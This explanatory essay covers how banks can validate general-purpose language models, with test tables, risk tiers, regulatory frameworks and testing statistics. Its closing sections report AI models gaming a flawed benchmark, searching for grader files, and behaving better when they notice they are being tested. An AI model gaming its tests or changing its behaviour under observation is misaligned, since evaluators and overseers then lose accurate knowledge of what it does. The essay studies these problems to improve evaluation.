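The validator uses half of the 600 questions for the first full test and keeps the other half hidden from the developers. The validator counts each wrong answer once, under its most serious error.

| Kind of error | Limit per 300 questions | First test | Second test, after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a wrong requirement | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaves out an exception that applies | 3 | 11 | 2 |
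| Makes up a rule where the manual has none | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gives no answer although the manual has one | 30 | 12 | 27 |
| All errors | | 28 | 32 |

In the first test the assistant answers 90.7% of the questions correctly, which would have met the limit the developers proposed. But it leaves out 11 exceptions, 8 of which concern accounts that one person runs for another, such as a child's account or one under a power of attorney. The validator then supplies the correct passages by hand and asks the 11 questions again. Payzun and colleagues recommend such reruns to separate the model's errors from those of the rest of the application. Nine of the answers still omit the exception, so the model causes most of these omissions, and improving the search would help little.

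The developers can't repair the vendor's model, so they make the assistant display the relevant sections, without an answer, whenever a question is about one of these accounts. In the second test, the missing exceptions fall to 2, the cases with no answer rise to 27, and the share of right answers falls to 89.3%. Under the developers' single limit, the bank would have rejected this version and approved the earlier one, even though this one is safer.

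The head of branches complains that clerks who get too few answers will stop using the assistant. The validator replies that 27 is within the limit he agreed to.

Her finding also matters outside the branches, so she passes it to whoever validates the bank's other applications of the same model. A bank that validates twenty applications in this way will learn a good deal about the general-purpose model.

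She approves the assistant on four conditions:

- Only branch staff may use it.
- The developers must have it retested before they change the model, the instructions or the search.
- A policy expert reads 100 logged answers every week.
- The bank switches it off if the expert finds two wrong requirements in one week.

The last condition needs a fallback, so the search page and the helpline have to stay in service. Breeden warns that without a fallback, a bank will be reluctant to turn off a system it knows to be faulty. Before the launch, the validator also repeats some of the test questions on the live system, which may, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out, answer differently from the version the developers tested.

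Some banks have done validations of this general kind. *Model validation of a generative-artificial-intelligence-based avatar for customer support in banking* (Gerhard, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Ava, which answers customers' questions at Commerzbank. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* covers an application that reduces the number of alerts in sanctions screening, where banks look for people and companies they are barred from dealing with. That use is very narrow and has a clear outcome, since an alert either concerns a sanctioned party or does not.

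These cases show that banks can carry out the procedure, but outsiders have more difficulty judging how severe the challenge was. For example, Iglesias and colleagues report that the chatbot's performance was robust, but they belong to NatWest's own AI research group and describe the results only in general terms because the application is sensitive.

### Failures that nobody named

A critic could accept all this and still object that the validator looked for only four kinds of error, when the model can make others. A scorecard can only get a number wrong because all it produces is a probability, but the assistant can produce any text. If a clerk asks about the rule that the bank must report cash deposits over $10,000, the assistant might explain the rule correctly, then add that a customer can avoid the report by splitting the deposit. Splitting deposits for that purpose is a crime in the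 United States, and none of the four categories covers advice to commit a crime.

Clerks are unpredictable too. One might paste in a customer's letter and ask for a translation, the sort of unplanned use that American Banker warned about. Breeden agrees that a system can pass every check and still go wrong on its first day, when someone asks it a question that nobody expected.

The defenders' best reply is that a bank can limit the damage from a failure without predicting it. The policy assistant has no connection to customer records, so it can't reveal them no matter how the model behaves. It can't move money or send an email either. Only branch staff see its answers, and many of them would recognise the advice about deposits as wrong.

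Filters are less dependable than limits on access. A filter can look for split deposits only if somebody has thought of them, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that filters are typically additional models, which can also make mistakes. The bank could avoid this by listing what it allows instead of what it forbids. A filter that let through only sentences closely matching the manual would stop the advice about deposits, but it would also stop most useful explanations. The application would then do little more than the bank's search page, at greater expense.

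The reply is fairly convincing for the policy assistant, because nearly all the harm the assistant can do has to pass through a clerk who can check the manual. Incomplete specifications are also nothing new. The scorecard's developers hadn't listed brokers as a possible source of error, but the validator still found the fault.

The bank still cannot estimate how often unnamed failures will occur. Gerhard and colleagues accept that generative systems from vendors carry a higher residual risk, the risk that remains after testing and controls. Informa Connect wants banks to include this risk openly in their risk appetite, the amount of risk they have agreed to take. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) similarly treats exhaustive validation of language models in general as infeasible. It still considers testing before launch worthwhile and recommends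 further controls while the system is running.

### Open-ended assistants and agents

The method works because the use is narrow. It gets weaker as the use widens, and with Copilot the bank again has no specification. Bhattacharyya and colleagues include drafting from open-ended prompts among banks' uses of generative AI, but the task-specific measures they give are for summaries and for answers from retrieved documents, where the validator can compare the output with a source text.

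Sharma's prompt library is probably the best way to validate an open-ended assistant such as Copilot, provided that the bank also stops staff from typing their own prompts. Copilot then becomes a set of applications that the bank can validate one at a time. Without that restriction, staff can still use prompts other than the forty the bank has validated.

Agents that choose their own steps are difficult to validate even when their purpose is narrow. Suppose the bank extends the policy assistant so that it can open accounts, which involves reading the manual, looking up the customer, checking documents and filling in the form. The purpose is clear and the bank can inspect the finished account, but as Payzun and colleagues point out, a result can look correct even though the agent used the wrong source, ignored a permission or failed to refer a doubtful case to a person. For example, the new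 account might be in order even though the agent never checked the customer's passport.

The validator therefore has to examine the steps as well as the result, and there are too many possible sequences of steps to test them all. The original assistant always searched the manual and then answered, whereas an agent that chooses among six tools at each of eight steps can proceed in 6⁸ ways, or about 1.7 million.

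The bank could prescribe the order of the steps, which would make the agent testable again but much less useful. Or it could leave the order free and restrict what the agent may do, for instance by letting it prepare an account that only a clerk can open. Payzun and colleagues would inspect the record of an agent's steps more closely the more authority the agent has over real systems. They also say that researchers have yet to develop better methods for this inspection.

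## The view that scrutiny should follow the consequences of use

Some supervisors want banks to decide how strictly to control a system by asking what would happen if it failed and how much it may do on its own. For example, a bank can let an agent prepare an account but not open it, which makes the agent safer even if the bank learns nothing new about the underlying model. Supporters of this view don't have to settle whether anyone can validate a general-purpose model.

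### A payment program and a drafting assistant

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November, makes a good short case for this view. The OCC wrote that a simple rules-based agent that may start payments could present a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal text.

Suppose a bank pays its suppliers with a small program whose thirty rules anyone in the payments department could read in an hour. A programmer changes a rule and accidentally removes the check for invoices that the bank has already paid. The program pays up to 60 invoices an hour, each for at most $5,000, and nobody notices the mistake for four hours. The bank could lose as much as 60 × 4 × $5,000, or $1.2 million, less whatever the suppliers return. At the same bank, a language model that nobody can explain writes a muddled summary of a meeting,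 and a colleague who was there corrects it.

A validator who looked for the most complex model would have examined the drafting assistant, although the payment program needed more scrutiny. Following SR 26-2 would not have led her to the payment program either, because the program follows fixed rules and so is not a model under that guidance. The guidance also excludes the drafting assistant because it is generative AI.

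The case for this view gets stronger when the bank tries to reduce the loss. The most it can lose is the largest permitted payment, times the number of payments per hour, times the hours until somebody stops the program. If the bank lowers the largest payment to $1,000 and sets an alarm that stops the program within half an hour, the figure falls from $1.2 million to $30,000. The bank could replace the thirty rules with a language model and the $30,000 would stay the same, provided that the payment system enforces the limits. (A limit that exists only in the model's instructions is much weaker, because the model might not follow it.)

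A bank can sometimes know the worst outcome of using a model without knowing how likely it is or why it would happen. This is useful when the model comes from a vendor, because the bank may know very little about it.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

"Super intelligence" is the OCC's current term for AI. Researchers normally use it for AI far more capable than people, but the OCC adopted the term from Executive Order 14434, which appeared in the Federal Register in October 2026. It covers everything that US law already defined as artificial intelligence, along with what the OCC calls the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so both the policy assistant and a fraud detection model count as super intelligence. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative AI and agents, since SR 26-2 covers the other kinds. It also disclosed that it had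 prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the text.

As Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains, the document is a resource for examiners that sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves by it. Examiners are to tailor their work to the materiality of each use, meaning how much depends on it, and to the size and complexity of the bank. But a bank that expects an examination has good reason to read the document. The law firm Morrison Foerster makes the same point in a note to clients, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

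The OCC divides the framework into sixteen components and groups them under six pillars:

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls |
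| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

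Human controls and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars, which is why the last column has eighteen entries.

Under the first pillar, a bank may write down a system's intended and prohibited uses, who may start it, which data it may access, what actions it may take, and when a person must review or suspend it. This resembles the specification that the policy assistant's validator got from the developers. But most of these items are permissions, and the validator also had to get agreement on what counts as a wrong answer.

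Other components address failures that a good average can hide. Morrison Foerster report that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. For example, an assistant might answer 93% of questions correctly but once a year tell a clerk how to help a customer evade a reporting rule. The OCC's resilience component also covers outsiders' agents, such as a customer's own AI that logs in to the bank's website and moves money.

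The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A wrong summary that leads to a bad loan is a credit risk, and a wrong answer that leads a clerk to break the passport rules is a compliance risk. Banks have departments for both. This approach is sensible for dealing with the damage, but a compliance officer may not know why the assistant left out the exception or whether it will do so again.

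### Risk tiers

A risk tier is a group of uses that a bank controls with about the same strictness. The OCC gives examples of a method for sorting uses into tiers and of definitions for the tiers, but a bank may use different ones.

According to Morrison Foerster, the factors that may matter include the consequence of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how it affects customers and the bank's finances. The firm also lists how independently the system acts, how sensitive its data are, how explainable the system is, where it came from, what it has permission to do, and what else depends on it. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again when something material changes.

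The invented bank with the policy assistant might sort four of its systems like this:

| Use | Possible result of a failure | Who acts on the output | Can the bank undo it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts of internal emails | A colleague wastes time | The employee who asked | Yes | Low |
| Policy assistant | A clerk breaks a rule | The clerk | Usually | Middle |
| Summaries of accounts for loan proposals | The bank makes a bad $20 million loan | The credit committee | No | High |
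| Payment program | Money goes to the wrong party | Nobody | Sometimes | High |

The first three uses could all run on the same general-purpose model. A bank that gave that model a single tier would review either its emails too strictly or its loans too lightly. Sorting by use avoids this. The banks that called Copilot a productivity tool may well have been right about emails, but that label would not necessarily fit its other uses.

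Two of the OCC's factors, whether anyone can explain a model and where it came from, concern how much the bank knows about the model rather than the consequences of using it. The OCC's overarching principle is that a bank may classify by consequences, transfer of agency and human oversight "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system, but its longer list also takes some account of what the bank doesn't know. This seems right, because if two systems could do the same damage, the bank has more reason to worry about the one it doesn't understand.

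### People in the loop and on the loop

The tier also affects how closely people supervise a system. The OCC distinguishes between a human in the loop, who reviews and approves each output or action before it takes effect, and a human on the loop, who watches the system act without waiting for approval and has the authority and practical ability to step in. For example, a clerk who must press the button that opens an account is in the loop, while a supervisor who watches the payment program on a screen and can stop it is on the loop.

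The choice depends partly on volume, one of the factors Morrison Foerster list. If a proper check of an invoice takes two minutes, two people can approve all 60 payments an hour. At 6,000 payments an hour the bank would need 200 people, so it would probably move its reviewers on to the loop, where they would watch totals and alarms. They could stop the program only after some of the money had left, so the bank would have to lower the limit on each payment or accept a larger possible loss.

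Both arrangements assume that the person notices the error, which is a question for experiments on human reviewers.

### Validation, testing and independent challenge

The OCC's overarching principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences grow. For uses with higher consequences, it mentions "more independent validation" as one of several precautions, along with greater limits on autonomy, stronger controls, more direct human oversight and better resilience.

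The component on model risk management is similarly loose. In Morrison Foerster's summary, certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for developing, using, validating and monitoring these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the possible consequences, how fast the system changes, whether it gives varying answers to the same input, and how much it relies on models that a third party supplies or continuously updates.

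This view recommends adapting the work to consequences. The other three items are harder to interpret, because they make a system more difficult to validate without making it less dangerous. Suppose a vendor updates the model behind the loan summaries every month. One bank might conclude that it needs an independent test after every update. Another might conclude that independent validation is pointless because the result would be out of date within weeks, and so let the developers check their own work. Both banks have adapted the independence of the review to the rate of change. An examiner could object to the second bank's approach on grounds of safety and soundness, but this component would do little to support the objection.

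The appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may again depend on materiality. The policy assistant's validator had people outside the project write the test questions, and hid half of the questions from the developers. A bank could reasonably skip both steps for an application that suggests titles for internal newsletters.

The OCC puts internal audit, the department that checks whether the rest of the bank follows its own rules, in the same component as independent challenge. This component falls under assurance, the pillar about evidence that controls keep working. SR 26-2 has experts evaluate the risk of the model itself, whereas a challenger who examines controls checks, for example, whether the payment system rejects a payment of $1,001 or whether the supervisor can stop the program at three in the morning. She can do this without knowing anything about the model,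 so independent challenge of controls remains possible even if the sceptics are right about validation. But even if every control passes, she may still not know how often the assistant gives wrong answers.

### What examiners ask

State supervisors published a resource for examiners seven weeks before the OCC did. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors announced a framework for assessing the use and risks of AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms on 16 September 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the contents as questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) adds that the framework covers the generative systems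 that the federal guidance on model risk leaves out.

Including nonbanks partly addresses the Consumer Bankers Association's complaint that its members' competitors escaped this sort of scrutiny. However, the 79% is a share of the number of banks, regardless of size, and most of the very large banks have national charters.

The state examiners start by finding the AI. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026), a firm that reports no use of AI could still have to show its inventories of software and vendors, its list of approved tools and its records of recent platform changes. The firm may not have noticed that a vendor's update introduced AI, or that staff are using unapproved tools. A bank cannot assign a tier to AI it does not know it has, so any scheme of tiers depends on this first step.

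By June, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks about AI, concentrating on lending, customer verification and sanctions screening (Quartz, 2026, citing Reuters). They asked not only where a bank used AI but also what technical limits it had placed on its systems, how it organised human review, and whether it could shut a system down in an emergency. These questions largely concern consequences and controls. The agencies were mostly gathering facts and had not required specific practices.

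In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in late September that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, although recent federal guidance stopped short of setting rules for their use. The OCC's decision six weeks later to supplement existing practices instead of creating a separate regime is consistent with his argument. The argument is easier to accept for controls than for models, because examiners have long known how to check who may release a payment and can apply that skill to agents. Their experience with scorecards is less help in judging whether a summary left something out.

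Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve wants lighter scrutiny of low-risk uses, as Campbell reported in July in *Bowman* (2026). She also produced a consultation report with the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which the United States plans to present to the G20 group of large economies. Meghji, a commentator who once worked at a federal banking agency, describes the report as a bargain in which the intensity of governance depends on materiality. He predicts that examiners will be working from it in 2027, which is a guess but fits what Bowman and the OCC have done so far.

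### Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore

Supervisors disagree about what counts as a model, but they disagree much less about whether scrutiny should increase with the stakes. The consultancy CRA (2026) nonetheless describes approaches to model and AI risk around the world as increasingly divergent.

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published its revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods, with no exception for generative AI. Institutions are to rate each model's risk, considering factors such as its business use, complexity, autonomy and effect on customers. The supervisor expects reviewers to be independent of the developers, and the rating determines how intensive their review should be. A Canadian bank can therefore review a low-risk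 assistant briefly, but it can't exempt the assistant merely for generating text.

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority issued its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, when few banks had deployed a language model. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It defines models broadly enough to include methods with qualitative output, although it does not specifically address generative AI. This definition avoids the question, which arises in the United States, of whether a sentence is a quantitative estimate. The authority expects a validation function to provide independent and effective challenge. A bank can restrict the use of a model with known weaknesses or adjust its outputs, but only in addition to validating it.

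In SS1/23, the authority also asks banks to consider similar treatment for complex rule-based methods that fall outside the definition of a model but materially affect business decisions. A complicated version of the payment program might qualify, though the one with thirty readable rules probably would not. The authority also wants banks to set a model's tier by its complexity as well as its materiality, and a model that is harder to explain may count as more complex. A British bank might therefore examine a sophisticated model more closely than a simple one with the same consequences, while the OCC's principle suggests treating them alike.

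Under the British text, a bank should satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standards, and should also validate its own use of the product. A bank can try to validate its own use of a general-purpose model. But to meet the first requirement, the vendor would have to show that the model is fit for a particular purpose, and vendors sell these models without specifying one.

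The AI risk management guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed in November 2025 explicitly cover generative AI and agents. Under the proposal, financial institutions would judge an AI's materiality by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, and would apply controls in proportion. In a December 2024 paper, the authority had already described how banks used independent validation for AI of higher materiality and review by the developers' peers for lower-risk uses. Peer review is a reasonable substitute for minor uses because colleagues often have the necessary competence. But they may also want the project to succeed, so the bank gives up some of the objectivity that effective challenge requires.

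### Can a bank grade what it does not understand?

The main objection to this view is that a tier determines how much scrutiny a use deserves, but not whether the scrutiny will discover anything. The summaries for loan proposals, for example, belong in the high tier, where the OCC suggests more independent validation. If analysts may ask the model anything about any document, a bank that doubles its team of validators will collect twice as many examples of errors and still not know how likely the next loan proposal is to be wrong. *AI Model Validation in Regulated Financial Firms*, an alert from the law firm Cahill, likewise treats the usual back-testing and comparisons with rival models as unreliable for language models.

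Defenders of the view can reasonably answer that a bank should take authority away from a system it cannot assess. It could ban the summaries, or require the analyst to read the full accounts as well. Either restriction protects the bank but gives up much of what it wanted from the system, so a better test would still be valuable.

A bank also cannot choose between two systems by their consequences alone. Suppose two payment agents have the same permissions and the same worst case, so they get the same tier. Each makes 1,000 payments a day of $2,000 on average, but one sends money to the wrong party once in 10,000 payments and the other once in 100. The first would misdirect an expected $200 a day and the second $20,000. The bank would have to test them to find out which one makes fewer errors.

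Limits also work much better on payments than on judgements. Suppose a model helps decide small personal loans and slightly underrates applicants who write in imperfect English. Each refusal involves a small loan, and none would trigger an alert. After 10,000 applications, the bank may have broken anti-discrimination law hundreds of times. Discovering this requires comparing how the model treats similar applicants, which is ordinary validation work.

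The risks of small uses can also add up. Say a bank has twenty low-tier applications, each with a 2% chance in any month of a failure that costs $50,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a month. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more happen in the same month is about one in 26,000. But if all twenty run on one general-purpose model, and a fault in that model causes the failures, there is a 2% chance each month that they all fail together and cost the bank $1 million. The expected loss is the same, so a bank that reviews each use separately could easily miss the risk of a joint failure. The OCC does not require banks to add up their AI risk, but its factors for classification include the dependence of one system on another, and a bank's internal reports may include concentrations.

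The emergency controls must also exist. Examiners ask about them, but CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026) says there is growing evidence that most banks are not ready to explain how they govern the AI that SR 26-2 leaves out. CIMCON sells software for managing such risks, so it has a commercial interest in raising this concern. Still, the bank can't rely on its $30,000 limit if the half-hour alarm on the payment program doesn't work.

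It also matters who picks the tier. The head of a lending department who wants to avoid a long review has an incentive to describe an assistant as internal drafting help. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will keep asking banks what their effective challenge is for generative AI. It notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, but that these existed on paper and were not designed to challenge anyone. A tier that a department picks for itself and nobody disputes would have the same weakness.

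A validator can dispute the tier, though, without any knowledge of the model. At the invented bank, the lending department lists its general assistant in the low tier. The validator takes 500 of the department's logged requests, traces the outputs, and finds that 60 ended up in loan proposals. The department can hardly dispute this, and the bank moves those uses to the high tier. She then needs a test to find out how often the summaries leave out a guarantee.

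## Can testing replace a specification?

A validator who knows nothing about a model can still begin to measure how often its loan summaries leave out a guarantee. She collects accounts whose guarantees she already knows, has the model summarise them, and counts the omissions. This is behavioural testing, which means judging a model by its outputs for chosen inputs instead of examining how it computes them.

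The three positions on general-purpose models differ on how much such tests can prove. People who think banks can validate their applications rely on the tests for nearly everything the vendor doesn't disclose. Sceptics reply that no set of tests can cover everything staff might ask the tool. People who would base controls on consequences still need an error rate.

There is no obvious alternative to testing for the model itself. Bhattacharyya and colleagues concede that explaining a generative model's behaviour as a whole is very hard, and suggest behavioural testing as a possible approach.

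### What a clean test shows

Suppose the policy assistant had answered all 300 of its test questions correctly. Let p be the share of all questions that it would get wrong. It passes one randomly chosen question with probability 1 − p, and n independent questions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The validator wants the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. By convention, she rules out any p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so she solves:

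(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so:

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean tests, this upper bound is 1%. The assistant may be much better than that, or even perfect, but the tests can't show it. If the bank's 3,000 branch staff ask 10,000 questions a day, the assistant could still get 100 of them wrong.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Possible failures among 10,000 questions a day |
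|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests with no failures. If two experts each spent ten minutes writing the correct answer to every question, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about six years for one person, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

In the assistant's real test, the version that the validator approved made five errors in 300, leaving aside the questions it didn't answer. That is 1.7%, which would mean about 170 errors a day, and the same method gives an upper bound of about 3.5%. The bank may still accept this, because clerks can read the section of the manual that the assistant names. But the head of branches might have argued less about unanswered questions if someone had shown him the daily number of errors.

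### Three conditions

The bound holds only if the test questions resemble the real ones, the graders recognise every failure, and the tests are independent. These conditions are easier to meet for a policy assistant than for Copilot.

The assistant's test questions came from calls to the policy helpline. Clerks tend to call when they can't find an answer themselves, so these questions are probably harder than average, and the assistant may do better in the branches than it did in the test. But it may do worse if clerks put it to new uses. If 5% of what they type is a kind of request that nobody tested, such as translating a customer's letter, the 300 clean tests put no limit on the failure rate within that 5%. In the worst case all of it fails, and the bound on the overall failure rate rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, which is 600 failures a day. If staff may use the assistant for anything,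 most of their requests could be of kinds that nobody tested.

Graders also miss some failures. If they recognise only 60% of them, a clean result from 300 tests bounds the failure rate at 3/(300 × 0.6), or 1.7%. The validator can estimate the graders' detection rate by planting known errors, but she can plant only the kinds of errors she has thought of. A grader who checks an answer about cash deposits against the manual may confirm that it states the rule correctly and miss that it also suggests how to avoid the rule.

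Independence can fail without anybody noticing. Suppose the 300 questions cover 30 rules, each in ten wordings. If the model gets a rule wrong in one wording, it may well get it wrong in all ten. The 300 tests then count as little more than 30, and the bound is about 10%. When results within a rule are only partly correlated, a common approximation divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of wordings per rule and r is the correlation between their results. If r is 0.5, the 300 tests count as about 55, and the bound is 5.5%. A validator can estimate r for a manual with numbered rules. For open-ended requests, she doesn't know which ones would fail for the same reason, so she can't group them to estimate r.

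### Sensitivity to wording

Testing one wording per rule would be enough if the model gave the same answer however people phrased a question. David Garcia-Lorite of the bank BBVA and Raúl Merino of the insurer VidaCaixa tested whether this holds on a very simple credit task in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, published in October 2026. Their prompt described a borrower with an income of €60,000, yearly debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments, and included the rules for classifying borrowers. Debt payments of 30% to 50% of income meant medium risk, and the borrower's were 40%, so medium risk was the only correct answer.

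They worded the question five ways for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. They ran each version 100 times at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses the next token. The model's accuracy depended strongly on the wording. When it was wrong, it called the borrower high risk, which at a bank could mean a refused loan or worse terms. Telling the model to review the debt ratio before answering didn't solve the problem, and some attempts at clearer wording made the results worse.

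Larger models may do better at this, and a bank would probably choose a lower temperature than the two highest in the experiment. The result still matters for validation because the model had all the information it needed. A correct answer to one wording may not show that the model will answer another wording correctly. A bank can fix the wording of a credit classification and test exactly that wording, but it can't do this for questions that clerks type themselves.

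Garcia-Lorite and Merino also offer a way to measure such changes when there is no correct answer. They asked the same model to name the best music album ever. At the lowest temperature, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of 50 runs and *Abbey Road* in the other 10%. When an earlier message mentioned that the user was American, the shares became 36% and 64%. Their measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes:

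½ × (|0.90 − 0.36| + |0.10 − 0.64|) = 0.54

A distance of 0 means the shares did not change, and 1 means the two sets of answers have nothing in common. A shift like this may be harmless in music. But a validator would expect a distance near 0 between summaries of a loan application when only the applicant's nationality changes, so she could challenge a larger distance without knowing what a perfect summary looks like.

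How the application assembles its text can matter as much as the words. At the highest temperature, the model still recommended *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 2 of 50 runs when the user's dislike of the album appeared in a separate message before the question. When the dislike and the question came in one message, it never did so in 300 runs, although the bound above still allows a rate of 1%. A validator who tests the policy assistant outside the live system should therefore check that her copy joins the instructions, passages and question as the live system does.

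### Different answers to the same question

When a model answers the same question differently each time, much of the variation is only in the phrasing. In one of the album experiments, 50 runs gave 50 different texts but only five different albums. In another, 27 texts all named the same album. Two answers to a clerk agree if both give six years as the time to keep passport copies, even if they share few other words.

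A validator should care about differences in meaning. As Informa Connect notes, the validation of Commerzbank's Ava measured these with semantic entropy. The idea is to sort repeated answers into groups with the same meaning and compute:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If every answer is "six years", H is 0. If nine in ten are "six years" and the rest are "five years", H is 0.47, and an even split between the two gives 1. Semantic entropy helps a validator find questions that the model answers inconsistently, but it doesn't show whether a consistent answer is correct, since a model that answers "five years" every time also scores 0.

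An average can hide a serious failure in a single run. Informa Connect gives the example of twenty generated reports, of which nineteen read well and one omits a required counterparty (the other party to a deal). It recommends reporting the range, the worst case and the share of runs that breach a limit, along with the mean. Twenty runs are still too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, because one bad report in twenty is compatible with a true rate of up to 22% by the same 95% standard.

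Rare answers may not appear until after many runs. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino increased the number of runs from 50 to 300 in one condition, the number of different albums rose from 7 to 11. An answer that the model gives 1% of the time has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 runs and a 5% chance of not appearing in 300.

With 3,000 runs, the validator can ask 3,000 questions once each or 300 questions ten times each. Asking more questions gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate, because repeats of one question are far from independent, but repeats are better for finding out whether a particular answer is reliable. If the model gets a question wrong 20% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time, while ten runs will miss it only about 11% of the time.

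Garcia-Lorite and Merino add that nobody outside the vendor can verify that repeated runs of a closed model are independent. They started each run with no shared context, but if the vendor stored and reused answers, for example, a hundred runs might provide no more evidence than one.

### Do tests measure what they claim?

A bank choosing a model will probably look at benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. A benchmark score is useful only if it measures the ability the bank needs, and small decisions about format and grading can change what it measures.

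The album experiment shows how much the format can matter. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked the model for a list of the best albums, *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* ranked first in the combined ranking at every temperature. When they asked for a single album, the model never chose it, and *The Dark Side of the Moon*, which usually came third or fourth in the lists, came first. A benchmark that asks for one short answer may therefore be a poor guide to an application that writes paragraphs.

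Grading caused a similar problem in the credit task. One of the five wordings asked for a classification followed by an explanation, and some answers began with "High risk" but corrected this to medium risk further down. These answers are errors if the grader counts only the first classification, but if the grader reads to the end, the model was right in every run with that wording. The appropriate score depends on whether the loan officer reads the whole answer or a program copies the first line into a form, so the bank has to know how the answers will be used before it can grade the test.

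Models can also raise their scores without doing the task well. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a programming task from the benchmark TerminalBench 4.0, which had known flaws. The model did an unusual amount of the work outside the part of the program that the test timed, and tailored its improvements to the test data. A bank that bought the model for its high score might find that the programs it wrote ran slower than expected. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which studies such behaviour, reports that models have searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

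Both examples involve agents with access to the computer on which the test runs. The policy assistant has no such access, and the hidden questions and separately written answers in its test already guard against the more common danger that developers tune an application to its test. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) see an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. A bank with one narrow application can reasonably write its own test instead of waiting for those tools.

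### Models that notice a test

Even a realistic sample can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, calls this evaluation awareness.

On 2 December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) with a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

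These findings concern alignment tests, which check whether a model follows the goals people intend for it. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models play a research assistant at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the simulation from real use. The 96% also counts runs in which the model considered the possibility, and it doesn't show how often the model changed what it did.

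peralice measured a change in behaviour directly. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line, which stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Hobbhahn describes the same direction of effect, with more covert harmful behaviour when researchers remove a model's awareness of being tested and less when they add it.

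OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), by contrast, found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's aim moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the aim wrongly. A model that wrongly suspects a trick may avoid some other mistake but make the one being tested for.

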